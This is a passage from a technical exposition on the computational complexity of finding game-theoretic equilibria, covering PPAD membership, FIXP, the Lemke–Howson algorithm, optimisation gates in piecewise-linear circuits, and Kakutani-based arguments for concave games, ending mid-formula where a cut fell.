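Daskalakis and colleagues define the search problem with well-supported equilibria, so the ε-approximate equilibrium must still be converted into a well-supported one. Let K = 1 + 1/√ε, and suppose each player drops every strategy whose payoff is at least Kε below that of the player's best strategy. A player who had put more than 1/K on such strategies could have gained more than ε by moving that probability to the best strategy, so the dropped probability is at most 1/K. After rescaling, each player's probabilities have changed by at most 2/(K − 1) = 2√ε in total, and no pure strategy's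 payoff has changed by more than 2(r − 1)U√ε. Two strategies' payoffs can move in opposite directions, so the final error is at most Kε + 4(r − 1)U√ε, which equals √ε · (√ε + 1 + 4(r − 1)U). In the example, a well-supported error of 0.1 requires ε to be about 0.0004 and d about 16 billion, or 34 bits for each player.

Most of this fineness is due to Nash's function rather than to the game. When Talman computed equilibria of two three-player games, he coloured points by the payoffs themselves because he thought that taking the maximum with 0 loses too much information. Suppose, for example, that we colour each profile by the strategy that falls furthest short of its player's best reply, among all the strategies the players use. Let j be player p's best reply at any vertex of a p-stopping simplex. The vertex with colour (p, j) is at most 1/d away, so strategy j falls short of the best reply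 there by at most 2U(r − 1)n/d. By the colouring rule, no other strategy in use at the vertex with colour (p, j) falls short by more. That vertex is therefore a well-supported approximate equilibrium with error 2U(r − 1)n/d, which involves no square roots. In the example, d = 40 is enough, which takes 6 bits.

Whether a coordinate has 6 bits or 34 does not affect membership in PPAD, as long as the number of bits is polynomial in the length of the input.

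### Why the accuracy is in binary

The input specifies the allowed error as 1/A, and the reduction through Nash's function needs d to grow as A², or as A⁴ for well-supported equilibria. Each extra binary digit of A therefore adds only two or four binary digits to a coordinate. Payoffs can also be exponentially large, because U and λ appear in d only as factors.

If A were instead written in unary, as a string of A marks, 1/A could not be smaller than one over the length of the input. That problem would be easier, and its membership in PPAD would follow from that of the binary version, so membership of the binary version is the stronger result. For two-player games the two versions are equally hard, since Chen, Deng and Teng (2006) proved in *Computing Nash Equilibria* that the problem is already PPAD-complete when the error shrinks only as a fixed power of 1/n.

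Neither version asks for a profile close to an exact equilibrium, which is a different and harder task, as Etessami and Yannakakis showed.

### What another equilibrium problem has to supply

The path, the signs and the circuits depend only on the triangulation and on the condition that no point is coloured with a strategy that has probability 0 at that point. Another membership proof can reuse them unchanged if its candidate solutions also form a product of simplices, as prices or budget shares often do.

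The proof must first supply a function from this space to itself that is polynomially computable and polynomially continuous. Nash's function meets the first condition because the input lists rnʳ payoffs, so a polynomial-time algorithm can add up all the terms of an expected payoff. It meets the second because λ has polynomially many digits. The proof must then show that any point the function moves by a small enough distance is an approximate equilibrium as the problem defines it, and that this distance has polynomially many digits. A square root is acceptable here because it only doubles the number of digits, but a displacement as small as 2^(−A) would need too many.

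A natural colouring can violate the boundary condition. In *Variable dimension algorithms for unproper labellings*, van der Laan, Talman and van der Heyden (1984) remove the condition by also counting a colour as present in a simplex if the corresponding strategy has probability 0 throughout that simplex. They prove that a path still leads from the start to a simplex that has all of one player's colours in this wider sense. To get membership in PPAD from their argument, one would still have to give the path a direction.

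Reducing a new problem to one already in PPAD is often easier than building another triangulation. In a graphical game, each player's payoff depends only on the choices of a few neighbours in a graph, so a short input can describe a game with thousands of players. Daskalakis and colleagues place these games in PPAD by reducing them to three-player games. Goldberg notes that most standard kinds of concisely described games can similarly be reduced to two-player games.

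## When can an exact equilibrium be placed in PPAD?

The reduction through Sperner's lemma returns a grid point, which is always rational, so it cannot return an exact equilibrium of a game like Nash's three-player poker game, whose only equilibrium is irrational. Even when a rational equilibrium exists, as it always does in two-player games with rational payoffs, the grid may not contain it. Suppose that in matching pennies the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, except that the row player gets 2 when both coins show heads. In the only equilibrium, the row player tosses a fair coin and the column player shows heads with probability 1/3. No grid whose number of subdivisions is a power of two contains that point.

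The exact problem for two-player games is nevertheless in PPAD. Proving this requires either an extra step after the approximation or a different method.

### Almost fixed, or near a fixed point

Etessami and Yannakakis distinguish weak from strong ε-approximations of a fixed point. A weak ε-approximation is a point that f moves by at most ε, and the approximate fixed points found through Sperner's lemma are of this kind. A strong ε-approximation is a point within ε of an actual fixed point.

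If f has Lipschitz constant L, it moves any point within ε of a fixed point by at most (L + 1)ε, so a good enough strong approximation is also a weak one. The converse can fail. On the interval from 0 to 1, let f(x) = min(1, x + δ) for some δ between 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 1, but f moves 0 by only δ. A circuit can produce δ = 2^(−2ⁿ) by starting from 1/2 and squaring n times. With n = 100, any ε smaller than δ has more than 10³⁰ binary digits. So 0 is a weak ε-approximation for every ε that anyone could write down in binary, even though it is at distance 1 from the fixed point, the maximum on this interval.

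The same happens in three-player games, because a player's expected payoff contains products of the two opponents' probabilities, and these products can reproduce the squaring. Etessami and Yannakakis constructed three-player games of size proportional to n that have an ε-approximate equilibrium, with ε about 2^(−2ⁿ), at a distance of almost 1 from every exact equilibrium. For each exact equilibrium, then, at least one strategy has a probability near 0 in one of the two profiles and near 1 in the other. In two-player games, however, for any distance δ, some ε with polynomially many digits ensures that every ε-approximate equilibrium is within δ of an exact one.

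A weak approximation is also close to a fixed point when f is a contraction, meaning that it has a Lipschitz constant c below 1. If x* is the fixed point and f moves x by at most ε, then

|x − x*| ≤ |x − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ ε + c|x − x*|,

so x is within ε/(1 − c) of x*. Yannakakis applies this to the stochastic games of Lloyd Shapley, in which two opponents move simultaneously in a series of states and the game may stop after each round. The values of these games can be irrational, but finding strong approximations to them is in PPAD, provided that 1 − c is not smaller than exponentially small.

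### FIXP and the sum of square roots

Etessami and Yannakakis defined the class FIXP for exact fixed points. An instance is a circuit that maps a convex polytope to itself, using addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, maximum, minimum and rational constants. The solutions are the circuit's fixed points. Reductions within FIXP must recover each coordinate of an answer from a single coordinate of the fixed point by multiplying it by one rational number and adding another.

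Nash's function uses only these operations, so finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP for any number of players. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that the problem is FIXP-complete for three or more players. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) points out that FIXP is not directly comparable with PPAD, because solutions to FIXP problems are real numbers that a computer may be unable to print. A related class, FIXPₐ, contains the problems that reduce to finding strong approximations of these solutions, and its answers are rational.

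The evidence that strong approximation is harder than weak approximation comes from the problem of deciding whether √d₁ + … + √dₙ is at most k, given positive whole numbers d₁, …, dₙ and k. The sum may be so close to k that it takes a great many digits to tell them apart. The problem can be solved with polynomial memory, but in 2010 Etessami and Yannakakis described its membership in NP as a major question open since the 1970s.

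They reduced the square-root problem to three-player games. From the numbers in the problem, one can construct a game with a single equilibrium in which a particular strategy has probability either 0 or almost 1, depending on the answer. Approximating that probability with a constant error below 1/2 would therefore solve the problem. An error of 1/2 can be achieved trivially by always guessing 1/2.

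If strong approximation were in PPAD, the end of a line would be a short, checkable proof of the answer, and the square-root problem would be in NP. So would the seemingly even harder problem of deciding whether a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications produces a positive whole number. This does not prove that strong approximation is outside PPAD. Yannakakis notes that the discrete problems derived from FIXP can all be solved with polynomial memory, and that nobody had ruled out polynomial-time algorithms for them, although he thought such algorithms very doubtful.

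### Circuits that cannot multiply

The extremely small δ came from multiplying computed values. Linear-FIXP excludes such multiplication by allowing only linear arithmetic circuits, which compute piecewise-linear functions. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that Linear-FIXP equals PPAD.

To see why Linear-FIXP contains PPAD, take a two-player game. Add the payoff of each pure strategy to its probability, and replace the result with the nearest point of the player's simplex. The fixed points of this function are exactly the equilibria. In the modified matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players show heads. Heads earns the row player 2q and tails earns 1 − q, a difference of 3q − 1. The function is

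p → clip(p + (3q − 1)/2) and q → clip(q + 1/2 − p),

where clip(z) = max(0, min(1, z)). If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the first formula leaves it unchanged only when q = 1/3, and the second then requires p = 1/2. If p = 1, the second formula leaves q unchanged only when q = 0, and the first then lowers p. If p = 0, the second requires q = 1, and the first then raises p. The equilibrium is therefore the only fixed point.

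The same construction works for every two-player game, because payoffs are linear in the opponent's probabilities and a circuit with maxima and minima can compute the nearest point of a simplex. Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, so every problem in PPAD reduces to finding a fixed point of such a circuit.

In the other direction, an approximate fixed point of a piecewise-linear circuit can be turned into an exact one:

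1. Use SPERNER to find a point x that f moves by less than a very small ε.
2. Evaluate the circuit at x and record which input each maximum or minimum gate returned.
3. The points at which the gates return the same inputs form a polytope, and f is linear on it. Find the smallest t for which some point y of this polytope has no coordinate that f changes by more than t.

The last step is to solve a linear program, which takes polynomial time. Its optimal t is less than ε because x itself is a candidate. The optimum is a fraction whose denominator has polynomially many digits, so it has a smallest possible positive value. If ε is below that value, t must be 0, and y is an exact fixed point.

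For the modified game, a grid with spacing 1/1024 might give p = 512/1024 and q = 341/1024. Neither formula needs clipping at that point, so the linear program reduces to solving 3q − 1 = 0 and 1/2 − p = 0.

### Walking between exact candidates

The Lemke–Howson algorithm follows a path whose nodes are solutions of linear equations, so each node is rational and no approximation is needed. Papadimitriou's original proof for two-player games used this approach.

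In an equilibrium, every pure strategy is either unused or a best reply. To search for such a profile, we put nonnegative weights x₁ and x₂ on the row player's heads and tails, and y₁ and y₂ on the column player's. The weights need not sum to 1, but no player may earn more than 1 from any pure strategy against the opponent's weights. In the modified game, the column player earns x₂ from heads and x₁ from tails, while the row player earns 2y₁ from heads and y₂ from tails. The constraints are therefore x₁ ≤ 1, x₂ ≤ 1, 2y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ 1, so x ranges over a square and y over a rectangle.

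As before, RH, RT, CH and CT stand for the four pure strategies. A corner of the square or rectangle has a strategy's label if that strategy has weight 0 or earns exactly 1 there. When a pair of corners has all four labels between them, every strategy is unused or a best reply, so rescaling the weights gives an equilibrium. The exception is the pair in which all the weights are 0, where the algorithm starts.

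The algorithm drops one label, here RH, by moving along the side of the square that leads away from it. The new corner has a new label. If the other corner already has that label, the algorithm drops it there, and so on.

| x | y | Labels of x | Labels of y | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | RH, RT | CH, CT | drop RH by moving x |
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | RT, CT | CH, CT | drop CT by moving y |
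| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | RT, CT | CH, RT | drop RT by moving x |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | CH, CT | CH, RT | drop CH by moving y |
| (1, 1) | (1/2, 1) | CH, CT | RH, RT | stop |

Rescaling the last pair gives (1/2, 1/2) for the row player and (1/3, 2/3) for the column player, the exact equilibrium.

A pair that lacks only RH has one label twice, and dropping either copy leads to a neighbour. A pair with all four labels has only one neighbour, reached by dropping RH, so the paths end at the artificial start and the equilibria. The same argument works for larger games, with polytopes in place of the square and rectangle. In degenerate games a corner can have too many labels, but a small perturbation of the payoffs restores the structure.

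Membership in PPAD also requires the paths to be directed. Filos-Ratsikas, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions*, credit the orientation of such paths to Michael Todd's 1976 work. The direction at a given pair can be computed from the determinant of a matrix with one row for each label, in a fixed order. Each row contains the coefficients of a constraint that holds with equality at that pair, with every constraint written in the form "at most", so that x₁ ≥ 0 becomes −x₁ ≤ 0. The missing label's row contains the coefficients of the constraint that the path is about to drop or has just reached.

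Dropping the other copy of a duplicated label swaps two rows, so the determinant has opposite signs for the two ways out of a pair. Along an edge, only the row of the missing label changes, and the sign also reverses because the path moves away from the old constraint and towards the new one. So a positive determinant can mark an exit and a negative one an entrance. In the example, the determinant is 1 at the start and −2 at the equilibrium.

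### Paths that run to infinity

Every edge in the example ends at another corner because the square and the rectangle are bounded. For other games, adding a constant to make all the payoffs positive ensures this. More general pivoting methods do not guarantee that every edge ends at another corner.

Carlton Lemke extended the algorithm in 1965 to linear complementarity problems. Given a square matrix M and a vector q, the task is to find vectors y and v with nonnegative entries such that My + v = q and, for each i, at least one of yᵢ and vᵢ is 0. Many equilibrium conditions have this form, since either a strategy's probability or its shortfall from the best reply must be 0. Lemke's algorithm can follow an edge that never reaches another corner, which is called ray termination. The path then ends without a solution, so a membership proof has to show that ray termination does not occur.

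That argument and the formulation both depend on the matrix. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (Hansen and Lund, 2021) uses this method for two-player games with several moves, where the players may have only partial information about earlier moves. A quasi-proper equilibrium is a limit, as ε goes to 0, of profiles in which players make every mistake with positive probability, but make a worse mistake at most ε times as often as a better one.

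To enforce these ratios, Hansen and Lund restrict a player's choices at each decision to a polytope whose corners are the rearrangements of a list of roughly successive powers of ε. Describing this polytope directly for m actions takes 2ᵐ − 2 inequalities, too many for a polynomial-time reduction, but a formulation by Michel Goemans needs only on the order of m log m additional variables and constraints. Hansen and Lund then solve the complementarity problem with ε as a symbol for an infinitely small number, which proves that finding a symbolic quasi-proper equilibrium is in PPAD.

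*Unit Vector Games* (2015) notes that finding the equilibrium at the end of a specified Lemke–Howson path is PSPACE-complete. Finding the end of the path from 0ⁿ in End of the Line is also PSPACE-complete.

### Rounding an approximate equilibrium

The linear program used for piecewise-linear circuits also works directly on two-player games. It takes the pure strategies that each player uses in a well-supported approximate equilibrium and finds probabilities on them that minimise t, where each of these strategies must earn within t of the player's best payoff from any pure strategy. If the minimum is 0, all of these strategies are best replies, so the profile is an exact equilibrium.

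The required accuracy can be calculated from the number of strategies and the size of the payoffs. If each player has n strategies and the payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to U, with U at least 1, the program has N = 2n + 1 variables, including t, and its coefficients are whole numbers of size at most U. The optimal t can then be written as a fraction whose denominator is a determinant of at most N! · Uᴺ. A positive optimum is therefore at least 1/(N! · Uᴺ), so any smaller ε guarantees that t = 0. For the modified matching pennies, N = 5 and U = 2, so an error below 1/3,840 is enough.

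This ε is exponentially small in n, but it has only about N log₂(NU) binary digits, so an input to the approximate problem can specify it. The proof through Nash's function therefore also places the problem of finding an exact equilibrium of a two-player game in PPAD.

With three players, the payoffs in the program would contain products of two players' probabilities, so the program would no longer be linear. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that approximating an equilibrium of a three-player game remains as hard as the square-root problem even when we know that the equilibrium is unique and uses every strategy.

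In 2013, Shiva Kintali and colleagues used approximation and rounding for personalized equilibria, in which players may match their own strategies with particular strategies of their opponents instead of randomising independently. According to Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, Kintali's group first reduced an approximate version of the problem to End of the Line through a fairly involved construction. They then showed that for sufficiently small ε, an approximate solution almost satisfies the linear programs that define an exact one, and carefully rounded it. Both the reduction and the rounding had to be tailored to the problem. In general, proving that the approximate version is in PPAD often takes substantial work, and the linear program may need further rounding steps before it applies.

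### Solving an optimisation problem inside the circuit

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues looked for a method that would not have to be rebuilt for each problem. Many existence proofs, including Nash's 1950 proof, map each strategy profile to the players' best replies and take a fixed point of that map. If a piecewise-linear circuit could compute the best replies, such a proof would also show that the problem is in PPAD.

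However, piecewise-linear circuits compute only continuous functions, so they can't reproduce the abrupt changes in a player's best reply. In the modified game, the row player's best reply changes from always tails to always heads as q passes 1/3, and at q = 1/3 every mixture is a best reply. Circuits that only have to be correct at a fixed point solve this problem.

The simplest example computes a step function H, which is 0 for negative x, 1 for positive x, and anything from 0 to 1 when x = 0. The circuit has an auxiliary variable z and replaces it with min(1, max(0, z + x)). If x = 0.2, this leaves z unchanged only when z = 1. If x = −0.2, it leaves z unchanged only when z = 0, and if x = 0, it leaves every z from 0 to 1 unchanged. The circuit may produce a wrong value of H away from its fixed points, but every solution of a Linear-FIXP instance is a fixed point of the whole circuit, including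 z.

The linear-OPT-gate extends this idea to optimisation. It minimises a convex function f(x) subject to linear constraints aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ and a bound on the size of each coordinate. It has an auxiliary copy of x and a variable μᵢ for each constraint, where μᵢ = H(aᵢ · x − bᵢ). It replaces x with

x − εv − μ₁a₁ − … − μₘaₘ,

clipped to the allowed range. Here v is a subgradient of f at x, which is the ordinary gradient where f is smooth and the slope of a supporting line or plane where f has a kink. The term εv is a small step that lowers f, and the other terms correct violations of the constraints.

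One example is maximising x subject to x ≤ 0.4, with x between −1 and 1. This is the same as minimising −x, so v = −1 and the gate replaces x with x + ε − μ. If ε is less than 1, x rises below 0.4, where μ is 0, and falls above 0.4, where μ is 1. At 0.4, μ can equal ε, which makes 0.4 the only fixed point. If ε were greater than 1, x would rise even when μ is 1 and would settle at 1, which violates the constraint.

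The general proof has the same two parts. If a fixed point x satisfies the constraints, only constraints that hold with equality can have a positive μᵢ, and the terms balance. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which guarantee an optimum when f is convex. If x violated a constraint, εv would have to balance the corrections, but Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that this is impossible for small enough ε. They take ε = γ/K, where K is an upper bound on the length of v. The positive number γ is computed from the constraint coefficients so that the net correction always exceeds it in proportion to the distance from the region that the violated constraints define. Both K and γ have polynomially many digits.

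*FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* (2021) introduced an earlier gate for FIXP that uses a multiplier depending on x instead of the constant ε. This makes it easier to prove that x satisfies the constraints, but requires multiplying two computed values.

### Which programs the gate accepts

For a two-player game, the circuit has one gate for each player. The gate's variables are the player's probabilities, constrained to be nonnegative and add up to 1, and its objective is the player's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy. The circuit maps a strategy profile to the two gates' outputs. At a fixed point, each player's strategy is a best reply, so the profile is an equilibrium. This turns Nash's 1950 proof into a proof of membership in PPAD for two-player games, even though the map in Nash's proof is set-valued.

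The gate accepts an optimisation problem under these conditions:

- At least one point satisfies the constraints, and the variables are bounded.
- The coefficients aᵢ are fixed when the circuit is built. The right-hand sides bᵢ may be computed by other parts of the circuit.
- The objective is convex, and a piecewise-linear circuit, possibly with auxiliary variables, computes its subgradient. The objective itself can be quadratic.

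The two-player game meets these conditions because the opponent's probabilities appear only in the objective, whose gradient is linear in them. With three players, the gradient contains products of the opponents' probabilities.

The coefficients must be fixed. If the gate could minimise x subject to ax ≥ 1, where a is computed by the circuit, it would calculate 1/a. A circuit could then map y to 2/y on the interval from 1 to 2, where the only fixed point is √2. No piecewise-linear circuit can do this, because every such circuit that maps the interval to itself has a rational fixed point.

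The gate can also solve systems of conditional constraints of the form "if hᵢ(y) > 0, then aᵢ · x ≤ bᵢ", where y is an input and hᵢ is piecewise linear. It does this by minimising the sum of max(0, hᵢ(y)) · max(0, aᵢ · x − bᵢ). If the system has a solution, the minimum is 0, so every constraint whose condition is met holds. When hᵢ(y) = 0, the constraint does not apply, so the answer can change continuously from one value to another.

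Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues used the gate to replace or extend proofs for a range of games:

| Problem | Earlier proof | Proof with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibria of two-player games | complementary pivoting | one linear program per player |
| ε-proper equilibria, where worse mistakes are rarer | pivoting, with a special description of the strategy polytope | one system of conditional constraints per player |
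| Personalized equilibria | approximation and rounding | one linear program per player |
| Traffic games with a continuum of drivers | a new pivoting algorithm, for linear delays | best replies; also covers piecewise-linear delays |
| Traffic games with players who split their load | a new path-following method, for linear delays | best replies; also covers piecewise-linear delays |

They also proved new results for games in which one player's choice restricts what the others may do, and simplified proofs for markets, pacing equilibria in auctions and fair division. Equilibria of general concave games can be irrational, so only approximate equilibria can be in PPAD for these games. The gate applies to the concave games in which a piecewise-linear circuit computes the slopes of the payoffs.

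Another advantage is that the input can use a short Boolean circuit to describe a function with exponentially many linear pieces. A complementarity problem with a variable for each piece would be too large to write down. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues instead use the step function H to extract the binary digits of a number, run the Boolean circuit on them, and interpolate between the circuit's outputs. Digit extraction fails at whole numbers, where a digit jumps, so they calculate the result from two shifted copies of the number and switch between them before either reaches a jump.

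The gate's advantage lies in proving membership. Pivoting algorithms often perform well in practice, and a complementarity formulation comes with one.

### Stochastic games in which players take turns

Hansen and Nie (2025) used the gate in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* for a problem where the usual existence proof multiplies variables. In their games, play moves between finitely many states. Each state has one controlling player, who chooses an action there. Both players then receive rewards, and chance determines the next state. A reward received one round later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. A stationary strategy chooses actions with the same probabilities whenever play returns to a state.

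Every such game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies, but it may require randomising. The existence proof takes a fixed point of a map on the players' strategies and the values they assign to the states. If player 1 controls a state, player 2's value there is the average of what player 1's possible actions are worth to player 2, weighted by player 1's probabilities. Computing this average means multiplying probabilities by values, and both are variables, so a piecewise-linear circuit cannot do it.

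Hansen and Nie remove the strategies from the fixed-point problem and keep only the values. Player 1's value at the state is the highest value among player 1's actions. Player 2's value may be any number between the lowest and highest that player 2 receives from player 1's best actions. For example, suppose three actions have these values:

| Action | Value to player 1 | Value to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
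| a | 5 | 2 |
| b | 5 | 6 |
| c | 3 | 9 |

Player 1's value is 5, and player 2's can be anything from 2 to 6. If the fixed point gives player 2 a value of 3, player 1 can produce that value by choosing a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4. Once the values are known, we can find such probabilities for every state by solving a linear program.

The circuit has to produce a number in the right interval, even though the best actions are not given in advance. It goes through the actions one at a time and keeps a running value z for player 2. If the next action is worse for player 1 than the best so far, z stays the same. If it is better, z becomes player 2's value for that action. If it is equally good, z may be anything between its current value and player 2's value for that action. These are conditional constraints, so the gate can enforce them.

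This places the exact problem in PPAD. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang had already proved it PPAD-hard, so it is PPAD-complete. The proof also shows that a game with rational rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor always has a rational stationary equilibrium, and that Lemke's algorithm could in principle find one. It is still unknown whether an algorithm based on this would work well in practice.

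With three players, player 1's probabilities would have to produce the right values for two other players at once, and having a separate interval for each does not guarantee that such probabilities exist. Hansen and Nie constructed three-player games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational. Each player controls one state and either ends the game or passes the move on. The rewards depend on a whole number a, and the probability of passing involves √a. For a = 2, every player passes with probability about 0.919.

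The proof then adds a fourth player, who chooses between a fixed reward and a lottery over several of these games. With suitable rewards, the lottery is better exactly when a given sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number. A separate polynomial-time test handles the case where the two are equal. Finding an exact equilibrium of the four-player game therefore solves the square-root problem. *FIXP-membership via Convex Optimization* shows that, if players may also move simultaneously, finding an exact stationary equilibrium with any number of players is FIXP-complete.

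## What happens when best responses are sets of strategies?

The linear-OPT-gate of Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues can handle the set-valued map in Nash's 1950 proof, but it requires piecewise-linear slopes and constraints with fixed coefficients. Economists have used set-valued maps to prove that equilibria exist in far more general games and markets. One can place approximate versions of these equilibrium problems in PPAD by applying Sperner's lemma directly to the set-valued map.

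### Kakutani's theorem

Shizuo Kakutani published his fixed-point theorem in 1941. Let X be a closed, bounded and convex set, and let F assign to each point x of X a nonempty, closed and convex subset F(x) of X. Suppose F has a closed graph, meaning that if points xₖ converge to x, and points yₖ in F(xₖ) converge to y, then y is in F(x). Then, by Kakutani's theorem, some point x belongs to F(x). Brouwer's theorem is the case in which every F(x) contains exactly one point.

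In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities with which the row and column players show heads. The best responses are:

| Opponent's probability of heads | Row player's best p | Column player's best q |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | anything from 0 to 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
| above 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The profile (1/2, 1/2) is the only one that belongs to its own set of best responses. A function that picks one best response for each profile must be discontinuous where the opponent's probability is 1/2, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. For example, if both players break ties in favour of heads, the function has no fixed point. Kakutani's theorem requires the sets to be convex. If the sets at 1/2 contained only the two pure strategies, the graph would still be closed, but no profile would belong to its own set.

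### Describing a convex set with a circuit

In a search problem based on Kakutani's theorem, the input must describe a convex set F(x) for every point x of an exponentially fine grid. Papadimitriou's 1994 paper included such a problem, in which a machine lists the corners of F(x). This works for a triangle, but a high-dimensional cube has too many corners to list, and no finite list of corners describes a disc. A finite list of linear inequalities can describe the cube but not the disc.

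Papadimitriou and colleagues instead represent the set F(x) with circuits that work as oracles. Given x and another point z, a separation oracle either confirms that z is in F(x) or returns a plane through z with all of F(x) on one side. Given the same input, a projection oracle returns the point of F(x) nearest to z.

Even a separation oracle can be too strong a requirement, since the boundary of a convex set may have irrational coordinates. A weak separation oracle therefore allows an error of δ. It either confirms that z is within δ of F(x) or returns a plane that separates z, with error at most δ, from the points that are at least δ inside F(x).

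The ellipsoid method uses a separation oracle to compute approximate projections in polynomial time. It keeps an ellipsoid that contains the target point, asks the oracle about the centre, discards the half that the answer rules out, and encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. With a weak oracle, F(x) must contain a ball of known radius. Otherwise, F(x) could be the single number 1/√2, and no sequence of answers about rational points would show how small the set is. If the ellipsoid becomes smaller than the promised ball, this proves that the input breaks the promise.

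The problem also requires a stronger form of continuity than Kakutani's theorem does. Papadimitriou and colleagues require F to have a Lipschitz constant L in the Hausdorff distance, meaning that every point of F(x) is within L|x − y| of some point of F(y), and vice versa. The best responses in matching pennies violate this condition, because the row player's set changes from {0} to {1} as q goes from 0.4999 to 0.5001. Games therefore need some smoothing before the result applies to them.

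### Colouring by the nearest point

Given an accuracy α, the task is to find points x and z with z in F(x) and |x − z| ≤ α. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove that this problem is in PPAD by reducing it to high-dimensional SPERNER. The argument is easiest to follow with exact projections.

Take a fine grid on the d-dimensional cube with the standard triangulation. For each vertex v, let h(v) be the point of F(v) nearest to v. The vertex v may have colour 0 if h(v) − v has no negative coordinate, and colour i if the i-th coordinate of h(v) − v is at most 0.

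More than one colour may be allowed, and the choice must respect the boundary rules, which forbid colour i where vᵢ = 0 and colour 0 where any vᵢ = 1. A legal choice always exists because h(v) is in the cube:

- If some coordinate of h(v) − v is negative, choose the first such i. Then vᵢ is greater than hᵢ(v), which is at least 0, so colour i is legal.
- If no coordinate is negative and no vᵢ equals 1, choose colour 0.
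- If no coordinate is negative but some vᵢ equals 1, then hᵢ(v) must also equal 1. The i-th coordinate of h(v) − v is therefore 0, and colour i is both allowed and legal.

Sperner's lemma gives a panchromatic simplex with vertices v⁰, …, vᵈ, numbered by colour. The i-th coordinate of h(v) − v is at least 0 at v⁰ and at most 0 at vⁱ. Its value at v⁰ is therefore at most the difference between its values at the two vertices, which is at most |h(v⁰) − h(vⁱ)| + |v⁰ − vⁱ|. It remains to show that h sends nearby vertices to nearby points.

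Let v and w be vertices at most ξ apart. Projecting both onto the same convex set cannot move them farther apart, so h(v) is within ξ of a, the point of F(v) nearest to w. To compare a with h(w), choose a point b of F(v) within Lξ of h(w). Since F(w) also has a point within Lξ of a, b is at most 2Lξ farther from w than a is. The midpoint m of a and b is in F(v) by convexity, so it is no closer to w than a is. Apollonius's theorem gives the length of a triangle's median:

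|w − m|² = ½|w − a|² + ½|w − b|² − ¼|a − b|².

Since the left side is at least |w − a|², it follows that |a − b|² ≤ 2(|w − b|² − |w − a|²). No two points of the cube are more than √d apart, so the right side is at most 8√d · Lξ. Adding the three distances gives

|h(v) − h(w)| ≤ ξ + √(8√d · Lξ) + Lξ.

The square root is unavoidable in general. For example, suppose two segments start at (−0.01, 1), and one ends at (0.01, 1) while the other ends at (0.01, 0.9999). Every point of each segment is within 0.0001 of the other segment, but the points nearest to the origin on the two segments are about 0.005 apart, or 50 times as far.

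The distance from v⁰ to h(v⁰) is at most √d times the bound on each coordinate, or √d · (2ξ + Lξ + √(8√d · Lξ)). The reduction makes the grid fine enough for this to be at most α, and returns x = v⁰ and z = h(v⁰). With d = 2, L = 1 and α = 0.01, about 320,000 subdivisions per side are enough, so each coordinate takes 19 binary digits. Halving α adds about two binary digits to each coordinate.

With weak oracles, the projections have small errors, which the proof accounts for at every step. As with ordinary functions, a violation of the Lipschitz condition also counts as a solution, and the answer is only a weak approximation.

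### Concave games

In a concave game, each player chooses a vector, such as a firm's output of several products. Each player's payoff is concave in their own vector when the others' choices are fixed, and the allowed combinations of choices form a convex set S. Mixed strategies are a special case, because expected payoffs are linear in a player's own probabilities. J. Ben Rosen proved in 1965 that every concave game has an equilibrium, a point of S from which no player can gain by moving alone to another point of S.

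To find an approximate equilibrium, Papadimitriou and colleagues combine all the players' best responses into one maximisation. For a current profile x and a proposed profile y, let

φ(x, y) = u₁(y₁, x₋₁) + … + uₙ(yₙ, x₋ₙ) − γ|y|²,

where uᵢ is player i's payoff and x₋ᵢ stands for the other players' current choices. The set F(x) contains the allowed profiles y for which φ(x, y) is within ε of its maximum.

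The penalty γ|y|² smooths the best responses in matching pennies. If the row player maximises expected payoff minus 0.1p², the best p is 0 up to q = 0.5, rises linearly to 1 at q = 0.6, and stays at 1 after that. With the same penalty for the column player, the fixed point is about p = 0.446 and q = 0.545. At this point, neither player could gain more than 0.05 in the original game by deviating.

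In general, the penalty makes the maximiser unique, and when x changes by a small amount, the maximiser moves by at most a constant multiple of the square root of that amount. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove this as a quantitative version of Berge's maximum theorem, which describes how the solutions of an optimisation problem vary with its data. The proof for Kakutani's problem still works with this weaker form of continuity. The tolerance ε ensures that F(x) contains a ball, which weak oracles require.

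Let G be a Lipschitz constant for φ. Solving Kakutani's problem with accuracy ε/G gives a profile x for which φ(x, x) is within 2ε of the maximum. If player i alone then changes to yᵢ, only one payoff in the sum changes, and the penalty changes by at most γd if every coordinate is between −1 and 1. Choosing γ ≤ ε/d therefore limits the player's gain to 3ε.

An exact separation oracle for S gives an ordinary approximate equilibrium inside S. A weak oracle adds a second error, η, to the guarantee. The profile may be up to η outside S, and the bound on gains covers only deviations to points at least η inside S. The running time grows with the number of digits of 1/η, so η can be exponentially small.

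Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that the problem is PPAD-hard even for two players with unique best responses and payoffs that are polynomials of constant degree, so the hardness doesn't depend on best responses being sets. In their proof, one player chooses x₂ and loses the squared distance between x₂ and x₁, so the best response is to copy x₁. The other player chooses x₁ and loses the squared distance between x₁ and M(x₂), where M is a given function. An equilibrium is therefore a fixed point of M.

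A new equilibrium problem can inherit membership by turning into a concave game. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) does this for strategically robust equilibria, in which players protect themselves against opponents who may not behave quite as expected. A best response is then the solution of a max-min problem. In matching pennies, suppose the row player allows for an error of up to 0.1 in q. The worst-case payoff is

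p(2q − 1) + 1 − q − 0.1|2p − 1|,

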